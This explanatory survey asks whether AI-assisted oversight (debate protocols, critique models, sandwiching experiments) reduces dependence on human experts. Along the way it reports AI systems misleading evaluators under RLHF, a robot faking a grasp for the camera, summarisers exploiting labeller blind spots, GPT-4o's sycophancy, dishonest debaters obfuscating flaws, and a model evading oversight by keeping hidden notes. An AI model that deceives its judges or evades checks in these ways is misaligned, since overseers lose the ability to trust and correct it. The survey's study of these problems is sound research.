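# Whether AI-assisted oversight reduces dependence on human domain expertise

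## What expert checking involves and how AI is meant to help with it

AI-assisted oversight is the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. It belongs to a field that most researchers call scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the term. The first, from 2016, concerns the effective use of a limited supply of human oversight, and the second, from 2022, concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Google DeepMind prefers the name amplified oversight because "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of inputs (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). A practical question is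 how much domain expertise supervisors still need once an AI helps them check. Domain expertise here means the trained knowledge of a field that lets a person judge work in it, including what is missing from that work.

Picking the correct program by reading code can be hard, even for experts. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a database query meant to find the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. Suppose a school secretary who cannot program asks a model for this query. The model's query lists the first names of all dog owners and of all cat owners, then keeps the names that appear on both lists. It runs and returns plausible names, but it is wrong. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", although no Alice owns both.

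One system lets people check database queries without reading the code. It takes a list of candidate queries from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, and searches for a tiny database on which the candidates return different results. It then shows a person the database and asks which result is right. Answering requires no programming knowledge, and each answer raises the probability of the queries that agree with it. Eleven non-programmers used the system on 240 requests, each answering at most three questions per request. The resulting choices were correct 75% of the time, the same rate as the database experts who had originally labelled the requests, while Codex's own first choice was correct 59% of the time.

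The system still relied on experts. Expert programmers supplied the worked examples used to prompt Codex, and two of the researchers established the right answers, correcting 61 of the 240 original labels. The method also depends on Codex including a correct query in its list.

### The parts of expert checking

A programmer who reviews the pet query draws on several kinds of knowledge. They need to know facts, such as what each database command does, and to judge whether each step is sound, such as whether a list of first names can stand in for a list of students. They also have to notice that the query never uses the students' identity numbers, even though there is no sign of the omission in the code. A programmer who has seen duplicate names spoil such queries before knows that people and programs often make this mistake, and will immediately test the query with two students named Alice.

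Zhong and colleagues' software supplies most of this by finding the revealing example automatically. The secretary then only has to answer a question about pets. This division of labor works because a layperson knows what the right result looks like. If the query had calculated a pension fund's liabilities, a small example would still have spared the judge from reading code, but the judge would have needed to know something about pensions.

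Trained people also have trouble noticing what is missing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how students with Python experience evaluated programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers, so a program that failed only on such inputs would pass their tests.

### Training from human feedback

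A missed error matters more when the judgment is used to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind much of this work, relied on non-experts' preferences. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The person needed only to recognise a backflip, not to perform one or define it mathematically.

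Training rewards whatever looks right to the person judging it, so the result is, in OpenAI's words, "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". In one of the company's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

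Judges can go wrong in more ways when they evaluate language. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes summarisation models that learned from 60,000 human comparisons to copy whole sentences from the source text. The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and choosing the copied summary was a quick way to avoid inaccuracy. They even preferred an article's first three sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers disagreed, and they saw the problem only because they had a different idea of a good summary. The labellers' error was systematic, meaning that it recurred in the same direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind would have reinforced it.

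Researchers dispute how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen and colleagues gave student evaluators ten minutes per program and found that, after training, they approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often although correctness barely rose. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, which would make a reviewer's knowledge of typical errors less useful. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code behind the experiments. In the parallel task of answering questions about stories, the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. When they fixed this and other faults and used a newer model, training raised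 accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe, so the programming result is doubtful but not refuted.

They do accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. One of several likely causes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and began withdrawing the update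 three days after release.

### Which part each method takes over

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer. A judge, who may be a person or a model, decides which answer is right. The debaters supply the facts and look for the unsound step, so the judge can concentrate on the point in dispute.

A critique model takes over the search for errors in an answer and points them out for a person to check; OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews code, is the best-known example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, illustrates the hoped-for benefit with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a person could quickly judge a flaw once a second AI had picked out the few lines that contain it. The example is less convincing when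 the flaw is a missing clause, because the critique model has no faulty lines to show and the judge has to know whether a contract of that kind needs the clause.

Rater assistants help the people who grade AI outputs, for instance by searching the web for evidence about a factual claim. They mainly replace the rater's own knowledge of facts. The typical risk is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues found that assistants encouraged over-reliance when they displayed their own verdicts and confidence, while showing only search results and quoted evidence led to more appropriate trust.

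Formal checkers go furthest in replacing human judgment, but only for one part of expert checking. A proof checker, such as the kernel of the Lean system, is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so no person has to judge the steps. Someone still has to judge the specification, the precise statement of what the program or proof should establish, because the checker will accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for software in general, in which people approve a small number of stable decisions and contracts, and machines check the far more numerous code changes against them.

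Knowledge of a source's typical errors is the hardest part of expert checking to hand over to AI. A critique model can learn to recognise a type of error from examples, but somebody has to discover that type first, as OpenAI's researchers did with the copied summaries.

### Sandwiching and the expertise gap

To test whether any of this works, researchers need tasks on which they can tell good judgments from bad ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit the standard design, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than the judges but less than experts, gives the judges an oversight method, and compares their verdicts with the experts' answers. The experts can't help with the judging, since that would spoil the test, but without their answers nobody could tell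 judges who had found the truth from judges the model had misled.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI researcher Julian Michael says that if a method raises non-experts to expert accuracy, that is some evidence that experts could use it to supervise systems better than themselves. This inference assumes that the gap between novices and experts resembles the gap between experts and superhuman systems, an assumption no sandwiching experiment can test directly.

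Good tasks are also hard to find. Many experiments substitute reading comprehension, where the "expert" has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The judge's disadvantage is an information gap, since the models can read a text that the judge can't. A secretary facing a database query can read it but doesn't know enough to evaluate it, which is a skill gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that hiding a text does not weaken the judge's reasoning, while a future gap between people and AI would probably involve reasoning and persuasion as well. Success with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence about judges who cannot follow the subject.

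GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, measures the skill gap. Domain experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer by web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. Skilled non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. Looking things up evidently did little to replace training. The experts' scores also show that mistakes in an answer key can carry over into a sandwiching experiment.

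GPQA is no longer a useful test of current models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* states that the firm has stopped running the test on new models. The Diamond scores can't be compared directly with the human figures for the full set, because the subset keeps only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Even so, a model that answers nearly every question correctly leaves little room for experts to do better, so sandwiching with current models requires harder material.

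### Three senses of dependence

"Dependence on expertise" can refer to how many hours of expert time a system uses, how much expertise each judge needs, or whether the system needs experts at all. A method can reduce one kind of dependence without changing the others.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how often a judge must consult a debate's transcript, on the grounds that human time is among the most expensive resources. A low count would mean that an expert could judge a debate in less time, but it wouldn't show that a non-expert could do the judging. Debate also takes human time beyond judging. Michael expects that training models to debate well would take human feedback on the scale that developers already devote to RLHF. Bodkin and colleagues add that the volume of AI-written code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code exceeds what experts can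 understand.

Zhong and colleagues' experiment concerns how much expertise judges need. Judges who could not program matched specialists, but specialists had prepared the examples and decided the correct answers. Sandwiching results in general can show that less knowledgeable judges suffice for a given task, but not that a developer could have built or validated the system without experts. To show that experts are unnecessary at every stage, a method would have to work in a field where no expert had written the specification, trained the assistant or checked its record for systematic errors.

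### The hopeful and the sceptical position

Google DeepMind's researchers, who state the hopeful position most fully, expect capable AI systems to do the difficult work of finding and explaining subtle flaws, leaving people the easier task of evaluating those findings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still keeps humans in training, evaluation and monitoring so that human values continue to count, and treats the form of their involvement as an open question. Zhong and colleagues expect something narrower, that better models and better ways of finding examples will let non-programmers label a wider range of programs.

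Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap" that explains much of the scepticism. People want help from AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the help is reliable. Judges also bring biases, and even highly trained ones may assume that a model is competent because it usually is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists scalable oversight as a priority but cautions that techniques such as debate might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

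Much of the disagreement is about whether recognising a flaw that somebody has pointed out takes far less knowledge than finding it. In the case of the two Alices, it plainly does. In a long physics derivation, however, a judge may need the same training to assess an objection as to raise it, and may fall back on trusting whichever model sounds surer. Recchia and colleagues therefore want every oversight method compared with simple deference. If a model is right nine times in ten, a judge who accepts everything it produces will also be right nine times in ten, so an assisted judge has to do better than that before the assistance counts as oversight.

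## Mathematical results: how little a human judge must check in a debate

Mathematical work on debate concerns how much a judge must check when two AI models argue about a problem the judge could not solve alone. It belongs to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources, such as time or memory, needed to solve them. For a large class of problems, a judge can settle a dispute over millions of steps by examining one of them. But the judge in these theorems is either a short program or an idealised source of answers, so the theorems are much more informative about how many questions a person would have to answer than about what that person would have to know.

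### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI through zero-sum debate. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the models debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, only the objections that decide the choice.

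Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues think this should be tested for each kind of question. To see what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Alone, such a judge can only answer questions that are easy to compute. If one model supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as building a large timetable without clashes. With two competing models and enough turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, even if it would need exponentially many steps.

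Counting prime numbers shows why a second debater helps so much. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also state how many of them are below 500,000. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Nobody could check every number of up to 200 digits, but about 665 rounds of halving would narrow the disagreement to one of them. The judge would still only have to add and subtract counts and test one number.

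Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since the theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. A program is also a poor model of a human judge, because nobody can write down the exact rule people use to decide, for example, whether a contract is fair. Later papers therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer in one step. The rest of the task is an explicit procedure that consults the oracle whenever a judgement is needed, and the theorems give the number of times the judge must consult it.

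The black box makes the mathematics harder because some of the best-known theorems about a single powerful prover convincing a weak verifier are false once the computation includes such an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and recover the verifier's efficiency by making two provers compete.

### Checking a single step

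The main technique in these proofs is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. If every step is right, any objection fails when the judge checks it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits the judge must read. It represents the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the address of a faulty gate. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂(size) bits, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, just over a million, the judge reads at most 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit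 adds one more bit.

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the program use a polynomially long string of advice, which depends on the length of the input but not on its content. The proof applies cross-examination to the calculation that the judge would have made at the end of an ordinary debate. Alice writes out this calculation, and Bob challenges a single step of it. A judge who reads very little of the transcript can therefore decide anything that a polynomial-time judge can decide through debate.

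The researchers also prove that a judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three. For an input of a million bits, they say about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, but that figure leaves out a constant factor. If the judge's calculation needed a circuit of n³ gates, their formula would give about 63 bits. The difference hardly matters in practice, since both numbers are tiny compared with the size of the computation.

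The number of bits a judge checks is a poor measure of human effort, however. Checking a gate means comparing three values with a four-row table, while checking one step of a medical argument might mean reading a clinical trial. The researchers list two related open problems: how many queries a judge needs when some steps depend on human values, and whether that number stays low when the debaters have limited computing power.

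### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters with limited abilities are a problem because Bob has to find the faulty step and may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, but neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

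A large number with two large prime factors gives the simplest example. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice still claims that it has none, and splits this into smaller claims, each saying that a particular range of numbers contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method does that efficiently. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he chose again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor.

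The physics arguments were more worrying because they resembled honest ones. The debater chose a claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argued for it, and repeated this until enough false assumptions had accumulated. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. In one that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 statements, and the debaters' probabilities for any final statement differed by at most a few points, about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Breaking a question into small pieces can therefore require the judge to be more accurate on each piece, even as the pieces get easier to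 read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters work within polynomial time. Alice must write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check in full, and Bob searches all of it for an error. Because the argument leaves nothing implicit, Bob can find a flaw with a reasonable amount of computing. The judge consults human opinion about one disputed step, and the number of consultations does not grow with the length of the argument. For a long contract, raters would see a small, fixed number of sentences during training. Once the model is in use, nobody judges, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

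People often disagree, so the oracle in the main theorem answers "yes" with some probability instead of giving a fixed reply. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice carries out the plan and rejects one study, predicting that a rater would see such a flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the proportion who see such a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

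The theorem requires a number of ratings proportional to K², where K limits how far small shifts in raters' opinions can change the final result. This number doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol, 192 × 150² × log 100, gives about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step. A version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants, and a practical system would presumably accept much rougher estimates.

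### Uncertainty instead of a located flaw

Writing everything out takes the debaters a lot of work. For software, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to debates that narrow to a small part of a much larger argument, but they change what Bob has to do.

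Alice, now the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. In each round, Alice earns points for correctly predicting an inconsistency between Bob's earlier and later estimates. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

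The paper illustrates this with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. In an ordinary debate, Bob might claim that a function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to whether an external library behaves as documented. Bob objects that the company runs a different version of the library, which a person can quickly check without understanding the rest of the code. But if Bob suspects a bug and can't find it, he can assign low probabilities to Alice's claims. Alice then has to provide enough tests to make the code credible as a whole, even if each test is inconclusive. If the code contains a bug that neither debater can locate, Alice has no reliable way to show that any particular doubt is unreasonable.

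This works against some honest arguments as well, so the theorem needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument of 100 steps where any single error is fatal, ρ would be 100. An honest Alice who can find only unstable arguments may lose despite being right. Bob can still beat false arguments on average, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical subclaims, which are often unstable, could go to a proof checker instead.

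According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the definition of stability. The corrected definition replaces conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, with marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim taken alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

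The corrected result still has two limits. It holds on average over many questions, so it provides a good training signal but doesn't guarantee the right verdict in every debate. The bound on Bob's computing also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, so it grows exponentially with q. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

### Fragile arguments and untrustworthy debaters

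Two more papers from 2026 weaken some of these conditions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable must be incorrect or fail to support it. Checking one of those papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob reject that argument as too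 fragile.

The saving becomes large when such arguments are nested. Three levels with 99 subclaims per claim would contain 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level and the original claim is false, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 runs, each with one human judgement at the end, would then find a falsehood with 95% probability.

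The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. Further progress would need assumptions about how people judge, such as which kinds of questions they judge reliably.

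Debate also depends on one of the two models arguing for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption for some problems. The method relies on a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The model first works out claimed answers to all the questions that require judgement. The verifier then asks about one answer, restores the saved state and asks about another. Because the model does not remember the earlier question, it cannot adjust its answers to fit together. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

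The verifier then compares a random sample of the answers with the oracle's. This works when changing a small fraction ε of the answers would not change the conclusion, because a false conclusion then requires more than that fraction to be wrong. If ε is 1%, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error. In a test with up to 67 million oracle questions, the verifier consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times. The oracle was an image classifier, so the test measured the protocol's efficiency, not people's reliability. Guan and colleagues are interested in cases such as training a model to determine, from hundreds of pages of company records, which laws the company has violated. They want to spare a human expert from reading all the pages, but whoever answers the sampled questions may still need to know the law.

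### What the last question requires

None of these theorems specifies how much training a person needs to act as the oracle. The examples in the papers suggest this varies widely. Someone without programming experience could probably read off the version number of a software library, given access and a few instructions. In the caffeine review, the raters have to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, which is hard without training in research methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that interpreting contracts and laws takes human judgement, in the worst case that of an actual court.

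A debate about a medical treatment could end at a question that a layperson can check or at one that requires expertise. If one debater misquotes the number of deaths in a trial, a layperson can compare the quotation with the published table. If the other objects that too many patients left the trial for its result to be reliable, the judge must know when missing patients distort a result. The debaters could divide that question into how many patients left each group and why. The judge would still have to decide whether those reasons undermine this trial, and a general textbook rule may not settle it.

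Irving and colleagues considered whether a judge could follow an argument about unfamiliar concepts by its logic alone. In their example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. A person who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. They expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, and asked whether people are good at checking statements with words they don't understand. They also pointed out that people constantly reason with concepts they can't reduce to such mechanical rules. For example, the judge of a debate can't replace the legal concept of "reasonable care" with a symbol and check only the logic.

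Barnes and Christiano give another reason to doubt that small questions will always be easy. They argue that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts' concepts make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than a chain of simpler principles. An AI model may have learned comparable concepts from data. It could then produce the right answer but no argument that is both short enough to debate and simple enough for the judge.

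Debate can also rely on human expertise before it begins. In the caffeine example, the researcher's plan calls for randomised trials lasting at least six weeks and specifies the statistical analysis. Raters don't have to judge whether these requirements are sensible. In another version, Alice writes the plan and justifies it, and her justification can also be disputed. An expert no longer has to write the plan, but raters may now have to judge whether the statistical method suits the data.

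All these protocols also require some account of what counts as a correct solution. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on single-prover proof systems, lists as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, which would cover tasks that people do not know how to do themselves. In the current models, the verifier knows the procedure but lacks the resources to carry it out. The theorems therefore support the claim that these protocols can save expert time, provided that disputes end in questions the expert answers well, but not that a less knowledgeable judge can replace the expert.

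### When the oracle is systematically wrong

Asking more raters doesn't help when they share a misconception. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested taking majority votes, training judges and giving more weight to people who judge well. They also hoped it might be enough to know on which kinds of question people are unreliable.

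Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to tolerate human errors without knowing which answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. During the debate, Bob may choose up to that fraction of questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. Alice can win only with an argument that survives these changes, at least if both debaters have unlimited computing power. A true claim that depends on the answers to a few particular questions will therefore fail, because Bob can change those answers.

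The difficulty is deciding whether ε is a fraction of the questions people normally receive or of those that come up at the end of debates between trained models, since the two sets may be very different. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of ordinary medical questions would be useless if the debaters' strategies led most disputes into that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debates produce, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

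In the comments on Irving's post, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers for comparison. One suggestion was to have teams with more expertise and more time answer some of the questions. This would still require experts, but only to check a sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This would show how cautious the developer can be while the system still makes useful progress, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

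*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same gap. It outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage it. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that arise. Buhl and colleagues limit the system to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They also require a setting in which a few mistakes cannot do much damage. Even with these limits, they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

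Those restrictions would exclude many debates about medicine and law. Whether a treatment's benefits justify its side effects, or whether a contract term is fair, depends partly on values, and one wrong answer can seriously harm a patient or client. For factual questions in these fields, researchers can test the assumption of good human input by giving people with different amounts of training the questions on which debates end and comparing their answers with those of specialists.

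## Experiments with people judging debates

The mathematical protocols assume that the judge will usually answer the last question correctly. Since 2022, several groups have measured how often people side with the right debater. In the best-known experiments, the judges had not read a story that the debaters could quote, and debate helped them considerably once the debaters were skilled. Researchers have much less evidence about judges who have all the information but don't understand the subject, and that evidence is less encouraging.

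### Judges who had not read the story

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing explanation for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the two. The explanations did not make them more accurate, but short passages that a person had picked from the text did. A second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them. The judges' difficulty seems to have been that they had not read the whole text.

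In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used stronger debaters and let the judge control the length of the debate. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote, which the software highlighted as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round.

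The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The expert's answer was wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story.

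The mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. A quarter of the failures came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Practice in debating and judging could reduce most of these mistakes, without anyone having to learn a specialist subject.

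Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took the experts' place. Judges scored 78% in its debates and 80% in its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Judges also earned points under a rule that penalized confident mistakes and long sessions. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Only in human debates did judges beat that score on average: they averaged −0.89 there and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions.

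A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better debates from AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They recruited 30 people, gave them practice, and kept 21 whose verdicts agreed with one another and who explained their decisions well. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and two answers. Khan and colleagues used 89% as a lower bound on the score of someone who had read the story. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

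The judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Someone who had read the stories would then have had to answer only the other 35%. This is probably the best evidence from these experiments that debate could save expert time, although the judges were selected and trained for the job. Judges also varied widely in Michael and colleagues' study, where the better half were right in at least 90% of human debates.

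### Why a hidden text makes an easier test

Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell.

Suppose the question is why a pilot refuses to land. One debater says he fears an infection on the ground, and the other says he wants to protect his cargo. A verified quotation in which the pilot asks how many people have fallen ill supports the first answer. The judge initially knew less about the text than the debaters, but the quotation supplies the part that matters, so the judge now needs only ordinary reading ability to see which answer it supports.

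Quotation does little to close the skill gap of a layperson judging a mathematical proof. The judge can already read the whole proof, but needs to know whether line 14 follows from line 13. Similarly, in a debate about a medical diagnosis, a debater can quote a blood test exactly, but the judge still has to know whether the value is alarming for a patient of that age taking those drugs. The debater can explain why it is, but no tool can verify the explanation by matching it against a text. If the other debater offers a different explanation, the judge has to choose between two pieces of medical reasoning.

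Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They add that stronger models may know things they cannot easily cite. Michael and colleagues also say they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap.

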